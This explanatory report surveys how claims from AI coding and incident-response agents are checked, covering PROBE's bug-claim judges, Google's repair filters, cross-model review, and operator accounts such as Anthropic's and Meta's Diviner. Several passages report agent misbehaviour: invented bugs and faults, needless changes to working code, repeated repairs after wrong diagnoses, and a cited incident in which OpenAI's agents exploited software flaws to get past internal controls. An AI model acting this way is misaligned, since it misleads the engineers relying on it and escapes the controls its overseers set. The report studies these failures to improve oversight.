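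Some critics of AI tell the project to ignore all AI-assisted reports. In 2025, doing so would have saved the team many hours, but the project would have missed Rogers's corrections. By the autumn of 2026, it would have meant rejecting every report, including the one about the upload flaw.

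## Checks before a bug is reported or repaired: PROBE and Google's two filters

curl's maintainers had to work out for themselves which reported bugs existed. Software can do part of that work before a person sees a report or a patch. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested such checks on bugs that coding agents claimed to have found. *Abstain and Validate* describes two filters that Google put around an agent that repairs reported bugs, though neither filter tests whether the bug exists.

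### Searching 20 projects for bugs

Paina and colleagues had agents search for bugs in 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Nobody knows every bug in a program, so the team measured success indirectly. It took each project's code as of 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in it that the developers fixed over the next 18 months.

When the researchers told an agent to audit a whole project, it reported only three or four bugs. They therefore split the 4,468 source files into 740 groups and started a separate session for each. The instructions asked for every plausible bug, including speculative ones, but allowed an empty list if the code looked clean.

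Nine models searched all 20 projects, and a tenth searched five. In a typical run, each of the nine reported between 2,774 bugs (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 8,372 (Muse Spark 1.3), for a total of about 43,500. Across all 20 projects, no model found more than 20.8% of the bugs that the developers fixed, and at most 8.1% of any model's claims matched one of those bugs.

A claim that matches no fix may still be true, because developers leave many bugs unfixed for years. The team therefore drew 100 claims from each of the nine models and had other agents judge whether the claimed bugs were real.

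### Four questions about a claimed crash

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each claim separately. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it as well, and if those two also disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Each judge could read the whole project and run its code.

An invented example shows what the judges' instructions require. An online shop's program has a function called `print_label`, which prints the city from `order.address.city` on a parcel label. An agent reports that an order without an address will crash the program. The address in such an order is null, meaning it has no value, and a program that tries to read a city from it stops with an error known as a null-pointer crash. Claims of this general kind, about mishandled empty, zero or null values, made up 14% of the agents' claims in PROBE, compared with 9% of the bugs that developers fixed.

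The judge first checks that the code exists. If the shop's program has no `print_label` and no similar bug nearby, the judge rejects the claim. This step would have caught the imaginary HTTP/3 function in the report to curl. The judge doesn't reject a claim just for a wrong line number. If the function exists but starts 12 lines further down, the judge corrects the number and continues checking.

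The judge then searches the project for all the code that calls `print_label` and reads what each call passes to it, to check whether a null address can reach that line. If only the packing page calls it, and the order form refuses a blank address, the judge should reject the claim as unreachable, unless the documentation offers `print_label` to outside programmers who might plausibly leave out the address. The WebSocket report to curl would have failed this check, because an earlier length check protected the line it flagged.

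This step can also reject a real bug. For example, the shop might import a partner company's orders through an add-on whose code is stored outside the project. A search of the project won't find the add-on's call, so the judge may reject a crash that happens every night.

Suppose instead that the judge finds a second caller, which handles gift cards. Customers can buy these without giving an address. The judge writes a proof of concept, which has to start where a real user would. The script buys a gift card through the shop's normal order function and requests a label, which crashes the program. The instructions require judges to think of the most likely reason the claim might be false, such as an earlier check that blocks the input, and to run the test through that check.

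A successful proof of concept isn't enough on its own. The script may cause a crash in a way that no user could. For example, calling `print_label` directly with a null address would crash the program even in a shop where every order has an address. The crash may also be intended behaviour.

The judge therefore has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. If the shop documents that gift cards have no labels, and the "crash" is a clear error message to that effect, the program is working as designed and the judge rejects the claim. If the crash also stops the labels for every other parcel in the batch, the bug is real. To confirm it, the judge must describe a realistic situation in which it occurs, such as "a customer orders a gift card and a book together" rather than "someone passes a null address".

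This step can discard a real bug too, for example if the documentation is out of date. The judges also receive a summary of each project's intended behaviour, written by Claude Opus 5. They have to check against the code any part of it that affects their verdict, but a mistake in the summary could still mislead them.

Sometimes the judge can't build a proof of concept. If the shop's own checks keep stopping the test order before it reaches `print_label`, that is evidence against the claim, and the judge should reject it. If the crash needs conditions that the judge can't create, such as a full disk or two events at almost the same instant, the judge may confirm the claim by reasoning from the code, but only with low confidence.

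A team that accepted only claims with a working demonstration would miss some of the bugs that developers fixed in PROBE. Of those bugs, 21% showed up only in a particular environment, under particular timing or load, or when a person looked at the output. Testers can reproduce some of these with enough effort, so the team would probably miss at most 21%.

### What the judges decided

The judges confirmed 731 of the 900 claims (81%), rejected 130 (14%) and left 39 undecided (4%). The models differed widely. The judges rejected 5 of GPT-5.4's 100 claims and 35 of Claude Sonnet 5's. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 3,472 bugs that Sonnet reported would fail the check.

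The true share of real bugs is probably lower than 81%. One of the researchers graded 180 of the claims without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Researcher's verdict | Judges confirmed | Judges rejected | Judges undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (103 claims) | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Not real (34 claims) | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure (43 claims) | 35 | 5 | 3 |

The judges kept every bug the researcher considered real, but they also confirmed 9 of the 34 the researcher rejected. Leaving out undecided claims, the researcher considered 75% of this sample real and the judges 86%. The judges' instructions may explain part of the difference, because they include a warning not to reject claims just to be safe. The researcher was unsure about nearly a quarter of the claims, so some of the disagreement may come from claims that are hard for anyone to settle.

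Checking a claim costs much more than generating it. Muse Spark 1.3 produced its 8,372 claims for $164, but having the judges check them all, at 86 cents per claim on average, would cost about $7,200. That is still far cheaper than having curl's security team spend 1.5 person-hours on each claim.

A confirmed bug may not be worth a developer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the developers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. They found that agents tend to report local mistakes, such as a wrong comparison, while developers more often fix the program's failure to handle certain kinds of input. curl's maintainers have a similar problem with reports of real but minor bugs.

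PROBE measures the share of an agent's claims that are true, which matters more than specificity to the person reading them. It can't measure specificity because nobody knows which of the 4,468 files are free of bugs.

### Google's two filters

Google's filters apply later, when somebody has reported a bug and an agent is going to repair it. A developer reviews the agent's patches, most of which are wrong. The researchers tested the filters on 174 bugs that people had reported in Google's code. Each bug had a known fix and a test that the agent never saw. The agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to repair each bug 20 times, and 11% of its attempts passed the test.

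The bug filter runs before the agent attempts a repair. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the report but not the code and predicts whether the agent will succeed. Its guidelines favour reports that describe the problem clearly, name the file or function, include steps to reproduce the bug and suggest that a small change will fix it. If the predicted probability of success is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt the repair.

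The patch filter works after the repair, in three steps:

1. Software builds the program, runs the existing tests that depend directly on the changed files, and discards patches that fail. It also discards attempts that ended with a failed test.
2. A model reads the report and the original version of the files that the agent changed, then writes a list of what a correct fix must do.
3. A second call to the model compares the patch with that list and gives a verdict, from which software calculates a confidence score.

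The filters worked best together. Alone, the bug filter raised the success rate from 11% to 21%, and the patch filter raised it to 29% at its strictest setting, which keeps only the patches with the top tenth of scores. The existing tests raised the rate only to 14%.

| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter only | 39 | 21% |
| Both, keeping every patch judged correct | 33 | 29% |
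| Both, keeping the top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% |
| Both, keeping the top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% |

The filters that produce these gains also block real repairs. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that the bug filter kept only about 17 of those. The patch filter also rejects many correct patches. When there is one correct patch for a bug, the filter accepts it 54% of the time at its most lenient setting and 16% at its strictest.

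If developers see one patch per bug, the unfiltered agent gives them about 20 correct patches and up to 154 wrong ones. With both filters at the strictest setting, they get about 6 of each kind. The filters remove about 11 wrong patches for every correct one. Most teams would probably accept that tradeoff if they can still repair the skipped bugs by hand.

### A fixable bug may not exist

The bug filter predicts whether the agent can fix a reported bug. *Abstain and Validate* explicitly assumes that an earlier step, or the user, has already established that the code needs to change. All 174 test bugs were real, so the results can't show how the filter handles a false report.

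The filter might well let many invented reports through. The reports it accepted were longer than those it rejected (1,239 characters against 772 on average) and contained more code-like names. False reports written by language models often have these qualities. In the shop, the filter would probably reject a customer's report that "labels sometimes don't work" as too vague, even though it describes the real gift-card crash. It would probably accept an invented report that mentions `print_label`, gives a line number and proposes a one-line fix. A team that wants to screen out invented bugs needs a separate check, such as FixedBench's instruction to reproduce the bug or change nothing.

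Google also tested the patch filter on 198 null-pointer crashes that software had reported automatically. Each report included evidence that the fault had occurred, in the form of a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the crash. The researchers skipped the bug filter for these reports. Reviewers accepted 38% of the patches that passed the existing tests, and 62% of those that also scored in the top tenth.

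Proof that a bug exists doesn't show how to repair it. If the agent makes `print_label` do nothing when the address is missing, the gift-card crash goes away, but a parcel with a missing address might leave the warehouse without a label. In another Google evaluation, each of 50 bugs came with a test that reproduced it, and only half of the patches that passed these tests were correct.

The patch filter can miss this kind of error because a model writes the list the filter uses. One report asked for whole amounts of money to appear without decimals when customers spend reward points. The agent changed the format everywhere, and the filter accepted the patch because the model's list didn't limit the change to when customers spend points.

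### Asking one model to check another

PROBE's judges and Google's patch filter both use models to assess other models' work. *Built on Broken Assumptions*, by Cuadron and Gupta, tested how well reviewers do when nobody tells them where a mistake might be. Ten models had written code for requests based on the histories of 140 real projects, and hidden tests determined which implementations were correct. For each model, the study paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests.

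All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. They were right 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. These are four of the ten:

| Reviewer | Accepted wrong code | Rejected correct code | Got both halves of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

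Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost everything. GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the code, but rejected correct code about as often as wrong code. Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten but still missed more than three-quarters of the mistakes.

Using a different model as the reviewer changes how strict the review is but hardly improves its accuracy. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but only 37–52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 45–61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14–34% of their own.

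The reviewers could run the code as well as read it. In 94–98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran, but there was little sign that this helped. A reviewer that misunderstands the request will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. In a related experiment, four models wrote sets of tests from the request alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of the sets, depending on the model.

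The source of the expected result therefore matters. A null-pointer crash needs little interpretation once a realistic order has triggered it. A label with the wrong postage is harder to confirm because the reviewer has to know the right postage, and a test the reviewer wrote can only compare the program's output with what the reviewer thinks the postage should be. The hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's study were more reliable because the projects' developers had written them.

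### Why PROBE's judges did better

PROBE's judges agreed with the researcher on 93% of the claims on which both reached a verdict. Their job was easier than that of Gupta's reviewers, who had to look for an unknown mistake in code that its author had usually already tested. Each claim in PROBE included a line, an input that triggers the bug and a consequence, so the judge had one specific thing to test.

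Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, found a similar gap. They gave 11 models 212 programming tasks in which the original developers had introduced a defect that somebody later fixed. The models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but did so without the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to them, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time. Adding popular instructions for code review didn't raise the 14.8% rate.

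A specific claim doesn't guarantee a good verdict, though. Paina and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra look for errors in their list of 2,457 fixed bugs, and a researcher separately checked 100 of the bugs. Of those 100, the model rejected 17 and the researcher rejected 12, but they both rejected only 6. The 93% also measures agreement with one person's opinion, whereas Cuadron and Gupta's study used hidden tests to decide which answers were right.

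### What an outside check adds

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a reliable check helps. Agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before, and completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when hidden tests triggered the message "verification failed" after each failed request and the agents had one chance to repair the code. The message included no details about what was wrong.

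False alarms did little damage when they were rare. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, agents that received the message after correct work still left the code working about 98% of the time. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct code it reviewed. If it replaced the hidden tests as the source of the message, its false alarms alone would probably cancel most of the gain, and it would also miss 40% of the mistakes.

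## Incident response in production: what operators report and how they check

An engineer handling a live outage has no hidden tests or answer key to check a model's diagnosis against. Several companies have described how language models perform in this work, but most are describing their own systems or products, and few publish accuracy figures.

### Claude on Anthropic's own outages

Alex Palcuie is a reliability engineer at Anthropic who helps keep the company's model, Claude, running. His 2026 talk at the QCon London conference, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, drew on about a year of trial and error. He said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, although since January 2026 he has often asked it about an incident before opening his monitoring dashboards.

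Palcuie called Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with server errors. Claude queried the error records and found a crash in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks, so the crash alone didn't explain why the errors had started that night. Claude opened several failing requests and found that the bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created with the same email template. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Without Claude, he would have filed a bug for another team and not contacted the fraud specialists that night.

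Both the bug and the suspicious activity that triggered it were real. Claude found the activity because it kept investigating after it had a plausible explanation for the bug, and an engineer could have rerun every query it used.

Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed a recurring kind of outage at Anthropic. While a model writes a reply, its servers store intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, so they don't have to recompute them for each new word. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear, then both fall together. Whenever he showed Claude such a graph, it said that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, and he had corrected it six or seven times.

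Claude read the graph accurately but got the causation wrong, because losing the cache had caused the extra requests. More servers might handle some of the extra requests, but the team still wouldn't know why it had lost the cache. Palcuie worries that a new colleague would accept the capacity explanation immediately.

Palcuie can write the correct explanation into Claude's instructions, but he expects Claude to make the same kind of mistake in other situations. Such notes may help more than he suggests when faults recur, because Gopal and Krishnan's rules from one deployment more than doubled the number of incidents their agent solved in another. Palcuie's talk doesn't include a count of how often Claude was right.

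A later company post, Anthropic's *Claude on call*, describes Claude as first responder for another team, which runs the software that builds and tests code changes. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one incident, a colleague reported that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature flag, a setting that activates new code, and advised switching it off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal. The post promotes a product and gives no accuracy figures, though it does say that Claude isn't always right the first time.

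This team's Claude also keeps a log of resolved incidents and reads it at the start of each investigation, so an invented cause in the log could mislead later investigations. Palcuie sees the same danger in incident reports, where Claude tends to settle too quickly on a single root cause. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat the report as official until people have resolved them all.

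### Diviner: supported, refuted or unresolved

Meta has published much more detail about its own system. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in the infrastructure behind Meta's recommendations and rankings. The agent has assisted with several thousand incidents, and alerts start several thousand more investigations each month.

In Diviner, a lead agent draws up hypotheses and gives each question to a separate worker agent with only the tools it needs. Diviner marks every hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind the verdict. Each observation includes its source, the period it covers and whether the query succeeded.

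Diviner counts an empty query result as evidence only if the query ran properly, which prevents a common mistake. If a worker searches for rejected requests in one region and finds none, that is evidence against a problem there during that period, unless the query timed out or the worker lacked permission. Similarly, a past incident may suggest a hypothesis, but only data from the current incident can support it.

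When Diviner's lead agent proposes a conclusion, a reviewing agent compares it with the recorded evidence and sends unsupported claims back for another check. If time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment, which may rule out one cause or recommend the next test. Diviner never changes the production system.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and pointed responders in a useful direction in 60%, which presumably includes the 45%. Another model assigned the scores, using outcomes that responders had reviewed. The average score for groundedness, or how well the evidence supported Diviner's claims and reasoning, was 80%, which doesn't mean that 80% of the reports were free of unsupported statements.

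Diviner found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but only 30% of memory and resource problems and 25% of failures caused by experiments on users. Ghosh and colleagues explain that telemetry often shows the causal chain directly in the first group, whereas experiments require checks that separate correlation from causation. None of the eight categories they list has a groundedness score above 80%, and most are between 61% and 74%, so the overall groundedness score of 80% must come from a different mix of investigations.

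The team also compared Diviner with plain Claude on the same past incidents. The figures are average scores, and those for plain Claude were calculated from the differences that Ghosh and colleagues report.

| Set-up | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude | 19% | 39% | 68% |
| Diviner with Claude | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| Diviner with Codex | 31% | 47% | 74% |
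| Diviner as Meta runs it | 35% | 48% | 79% |

With the same model, Diviner found more causes and took about half as long, but its claims were no better supported. This is disappointing given how careful its rules about evidence are. A rule can keep a failed query out of the record, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still misread a successful one. The version that Meta runs did score 11 points higher than plain Claude on groundedness, but that comparison doesn't show whether the rules or other differences were responsible.

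In groups for which Meta's engineers had written specialised instructions, incidents handled with Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. In groups without such instructions, the reduction was 0–10%. Neither comparison was a randomised trial, so differences in the incidents or staff could account for part of the gap.

None of these figures measures specificity. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often Diviner names a cause for an alert that turned out to be harmless, an error that agents often made in tests on healthy systems. Every scored case has a reviewed outcome that allows causes to be compared, but many alerts never become incidents, and Meta now starts Diviner on early alerts that can be noisy.

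### When a lead costs more than no answer

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a plausible but unsupported answer is worse than no answer, because it can send responders to the wrong system and delay the repair, whereas responders with no answer keep investigating. They say that telling the model to be cautious doesn't solve this, because much of a model's training and testing rewards guessing.

An agent can save responders time by returning "unresolved" instead of a wrong lead, even if it finds no additional causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful lead saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. If an agent gives a useful lead in 60 of 100 incidents and a wrong one in the other 40, it saves 1,200 minutes and wastes 1,200, so the responders gain nothing. If it instead returns "unresolved" in 20 of those 40 incidents, they gain 600 minutes.

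A lead saves time on average only if its chance of being useful is above a break-even point, as with guesses on a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. If a useful lead saves *g* minutes and a wrong one wastes *c*, the break-even chance is *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is 60% when *g* is 20 and *c* is 30. If a responder can disprove the lead in two minutes, *c* is 2 and the break-even chance falls to 9%. A speculative lead can therefore be worth giving if it comes with a quick test.

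The argument is sound, but Ghosh and colleagues haven't measured how much harm a wrong lead does at Meta. They also don't report how many of the 40% of cases without a useful direction ended as "unresolved" and how many misled responders. An unresolved result can also delay a fix if people wait for it. Diviner takes a median of about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion, and the team warns that an experienced responder may fix a familiar fault sooner.

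### Atlassian's ranked hypotheses

Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, leaves the language model out of the diagnosis. In an account from CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud projects, Atlassian describes a system that produces a ranked list of hypotheses by statistical means. It works like this:

1. Software looks up which services handle the failing requests, which typically reduces the search from hundreds of services to tens.
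2. Separate detectors search the metrics, logs and traces of those services for anomalies.
3. The software groups anomalies that occurred within about five minutes of each other.
4. In each group, it starts from the service with the most severe anomaly and searches the services it depends on for anomalies that came earlier.
5. It ranks the possible paths and fills in a written template for each, with the relevant readings and traces.

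Part of the ranking depends on how closely the anomalies cluster in time:

time score = (1 / *N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ exp(−|*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ| / τ)

Here *N* is the number of anomalies, *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the times of two of them, the sum covers every ordered pair, and τ controls how fast the score falls as the time between them grows. If τ is 60 seconds, three anomalies at 0, 30 and 60 seconds score about 0.53, and three that occur at once score 1. A second score measures how severe the anomalies along a path are, how strongly its services depend on each other and how close in time the anomalies are. The overall confidence is a weighted sum of the two scores.

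Like EviRCA, this design rules out made-up readings but not false explanations of real ones. In Atlassian's example, a hypothesis has a confidence of 0.87, but this number describes the pattern of anomalies, not the share of such hypotheses that are right. A harmless surge of customers could also get a high score by slowing several connected services within seconds. Preferring the earlier anomaly is also risky, since Gopal and Krishnan's agent solved more incidents after they removed a similar rule.

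Atlassian publishes no accuracy figures, but it records whether responders accept, reject or refine each hypothesis and uses those decisions to adjust the weights. It plans to add a language model that can request more telemetry and revise the hypotheses.

### How many teams can check the output?

Agents that diagnose outages are now common. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) is a survey of 2,050 people who work in IT operations and engineering. Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells monitoring software, so it benefits if customers worry about unmonitored agents.

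*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of people in ten countries. Of the respondents, 62% frequently use agents to work out why a system failed, and 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. Yet 58% say they can reliably catch a model inventing an answer. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 14% say they can reliably catch inventions but can't measure output quality.

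Most respondents think agents help. Splunk reports that 86% see faster detection of problems, and Pogorelec adds that many see faster recovery, while 14% say recovery has become slower. One possible reason for the slower recovery is the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it, which they call the verification tax. The survey answers are opinions rather than measured recovery times, and a team that can't measure its agents' output may not know which wrong diagnoses it has acted on.

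### Invented actions in security incidents

A response to a cyberattack can go wrong even if everyone agrees on the cause. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, NDSS security conference, 2026) studies how to choose response actions. It describes a hallucinated action as one that looks plausible but is incorrect or unrelated to the incident. For example, a model might recommend patching a database server when the attacker entered through a file server.

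The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 incidents and suitable responses. They built 500 of these examples from attacks on their own test network, and larger models wrote the rest. During an incident, the method looks up current information about the threats that appear in the logs. The model then proposes several actions and simulates the outcome of each, and the method picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time.

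Hammar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that the chosen action is hallucinated. Under certain assumptions, they can make this bound as small as they like by spending more time on planning.

Extra candidates could help by making it more likely that at least one action is sound. If we assume for simplicity that each has an independent 30% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that all of them are hallucinated is 30% with one candidate, 2.7% with three and 0.24% with five. The method still has to choose a sound action, which requires the simulated recovery times to rank sound actions above hallucinated ones.

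Both conditions can fail if the model misunderstands the incident, because it may repeat the mistake in every candidate and every simulation. In Mehta's study of code repair, all five of GPT-5's patches failed on 19 of 50 bugs. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of failing, all five would have failed on only about 3 bugs.

In tests on logs from published incidents, the method reduced recovery time by up to 22% compared with general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. Neither this result nor the bound shows whether the model found the root cause, because an action can be right for an attack that the model has misdiagnosed. The method also assumes that an attack took place, so an analyst who suspects a false alarm needs a separate check for that first.

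### An order of checks for a live incident

The operators' practices and the earlier experiments suggest a sequence of steps an on-call agent could follow. Each step has some support, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. Palcuie's cache outages show what the steps would and wouldn't catch.

1. **Rerun the alert's query.** Palcuie gives Claude the query behind an alert so that it can compare regions, error types and the previous week. The agent should run it both for the present and for the time of the alert. If the readings have returned to normal and customers' requests succeed, there may be nothing left to repair. In a cache outage the errors are real, so the agent continues.
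2. **Confirm that the named component and change exist.** Riddell and colleagues recommend looking up the alerts and links that a diagnosis relies on. For recent changes, Palcuie's team keeps a record of important releases and settings across the company, which Claude can search. Claude's capacity explanation would pass, because the servers and the extra requests both exist.
3. **Check the time order.** Atlassian's system looks for an upstream anomaly that came first. A release at 14:10 can't have caused errors that began at 14:00. In the cache outages, requests and errors rise together, so this check doesn't settle the matter.
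4. **Look for evidence against the hypothesis.** Diviner can mark a hypothesis as refuted, and it ignores failed queries when it does so. If new demand caused the cache outage, the number of requests arriving from customers should have risen as much as the servers' internal work. If it stayed flat, the capacity explanation is wrong. An agent that never looks can stay anchored on its first idea, as some did in the Waterloo experiment.
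5. **Allow "unresolved".** Like Diviner, the agent can report which causes it has ruled out and which test to run next.
6. **Act, then check the symptom again.** Anthropic's team switched off the feature flag and confirmed that the errors had stopped. Ghosh and colleagues treat a rollback that fails to restore service as evidence that the change wasn't the only cause.

Some actions shouldn't wait for all six steps. Sending traffic to a healthy cluster works regardless of what broke the first one, and Palcuie recommends rolling back a suspect release immediately if that is easy. The middle steps matter most for actions that depend on a correct diagnosis, such as rewriting a query or buying more servers.

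The checks can also miss a real fault. An intermittent failure may be absent when the agent reruns the query, so after a normal reading the agent should keep watching for a while before it closes the alert. Missing telemetry can make a true cause look unsupported, which is a good reason to report that cause as unresolved instead of refuted.

### Should an agent answer the pager first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first to respond to alerts. Companies limit alerts because each one may wake an engineer, so they ignore small warning signs that later become outages. An agent doesn't need sleep and could examine every warning sign. It would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate the rest and prepare a fix, usually as a code change for an engineer to approve. It would page a person only when stuck. Tane is building a company on this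 idea.

Many alerts only need somebody to read the telemetry and decide that nothing is wrong, but each one gives an agent another chance to invent a fault. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 alerts, 43% of the more careful agent's diagnoses were correct. If the company lowered its thresholds and got ten times as many harmless alerts, with everything else unchanged, that share would fall to 12%.

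Tane suggests a two-week trial. A team gives an agent its noisiest alert, which everybody dismisses unread, and has it post an assessment before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded anything that the agent didn't. The trial takes little effort, but an agent that calls everything harmless could do very well on such an alert. The engineers also see the agent's answer before forming their own. A fairer trial would include alerts from known outages and have the engineers write down their conclusions before seeing the agent's.

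Tane also says that the only valid output of an investigation is a code change. That goes too far, because an investigation may properly end with "unresolved", and coding agents in FixedBench often changed working code when they hadn't been told they could stop.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but he worries about a complex incident in which an agent doesn't recognise that it is stuck. The agent might try a repair, make the outage worse and try again. People who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it kept acting. He cites a security incident as an example of how unpredictable agents can be, in which OpenAI's agents exploited unknown software flaws to get past internal controls.

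The evidence so far for Hochstein's prediction is mixed. Some agents in SRE-Marathon seemed to leave customers worse off, but most of those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Clark and colleagues found a more direct sign of the pattern he fears in runs without noise, where Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one.

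Much of the dispute is about whether an agent may act without approval. Diviner may not, and in Anthropic's post an engineer reviews most of the fixes Claude proposes, although a separate agent can adjust the rollout of new features by itself. *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT and engineering decision-makers by Grafana Labs, another vendor of monitoring software, found that 52% were comfortable with AI fully resolving incidents on its own.

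Palcuie raises a problem that approval doesn't solve. Engineers learn to handle hard incidents by working through easy ones, so if agents take the easy ones, the engineer paged for a hard one may be out of practice. A company could have engineers diagnose some routine incidents themselves before they see the agent's answer. It could also let an agent make one reversible change, then require it to page someone if the symptom persists. That would wake engineers for some faults that a second attempt would have fixed, but they would have only one change to undo.
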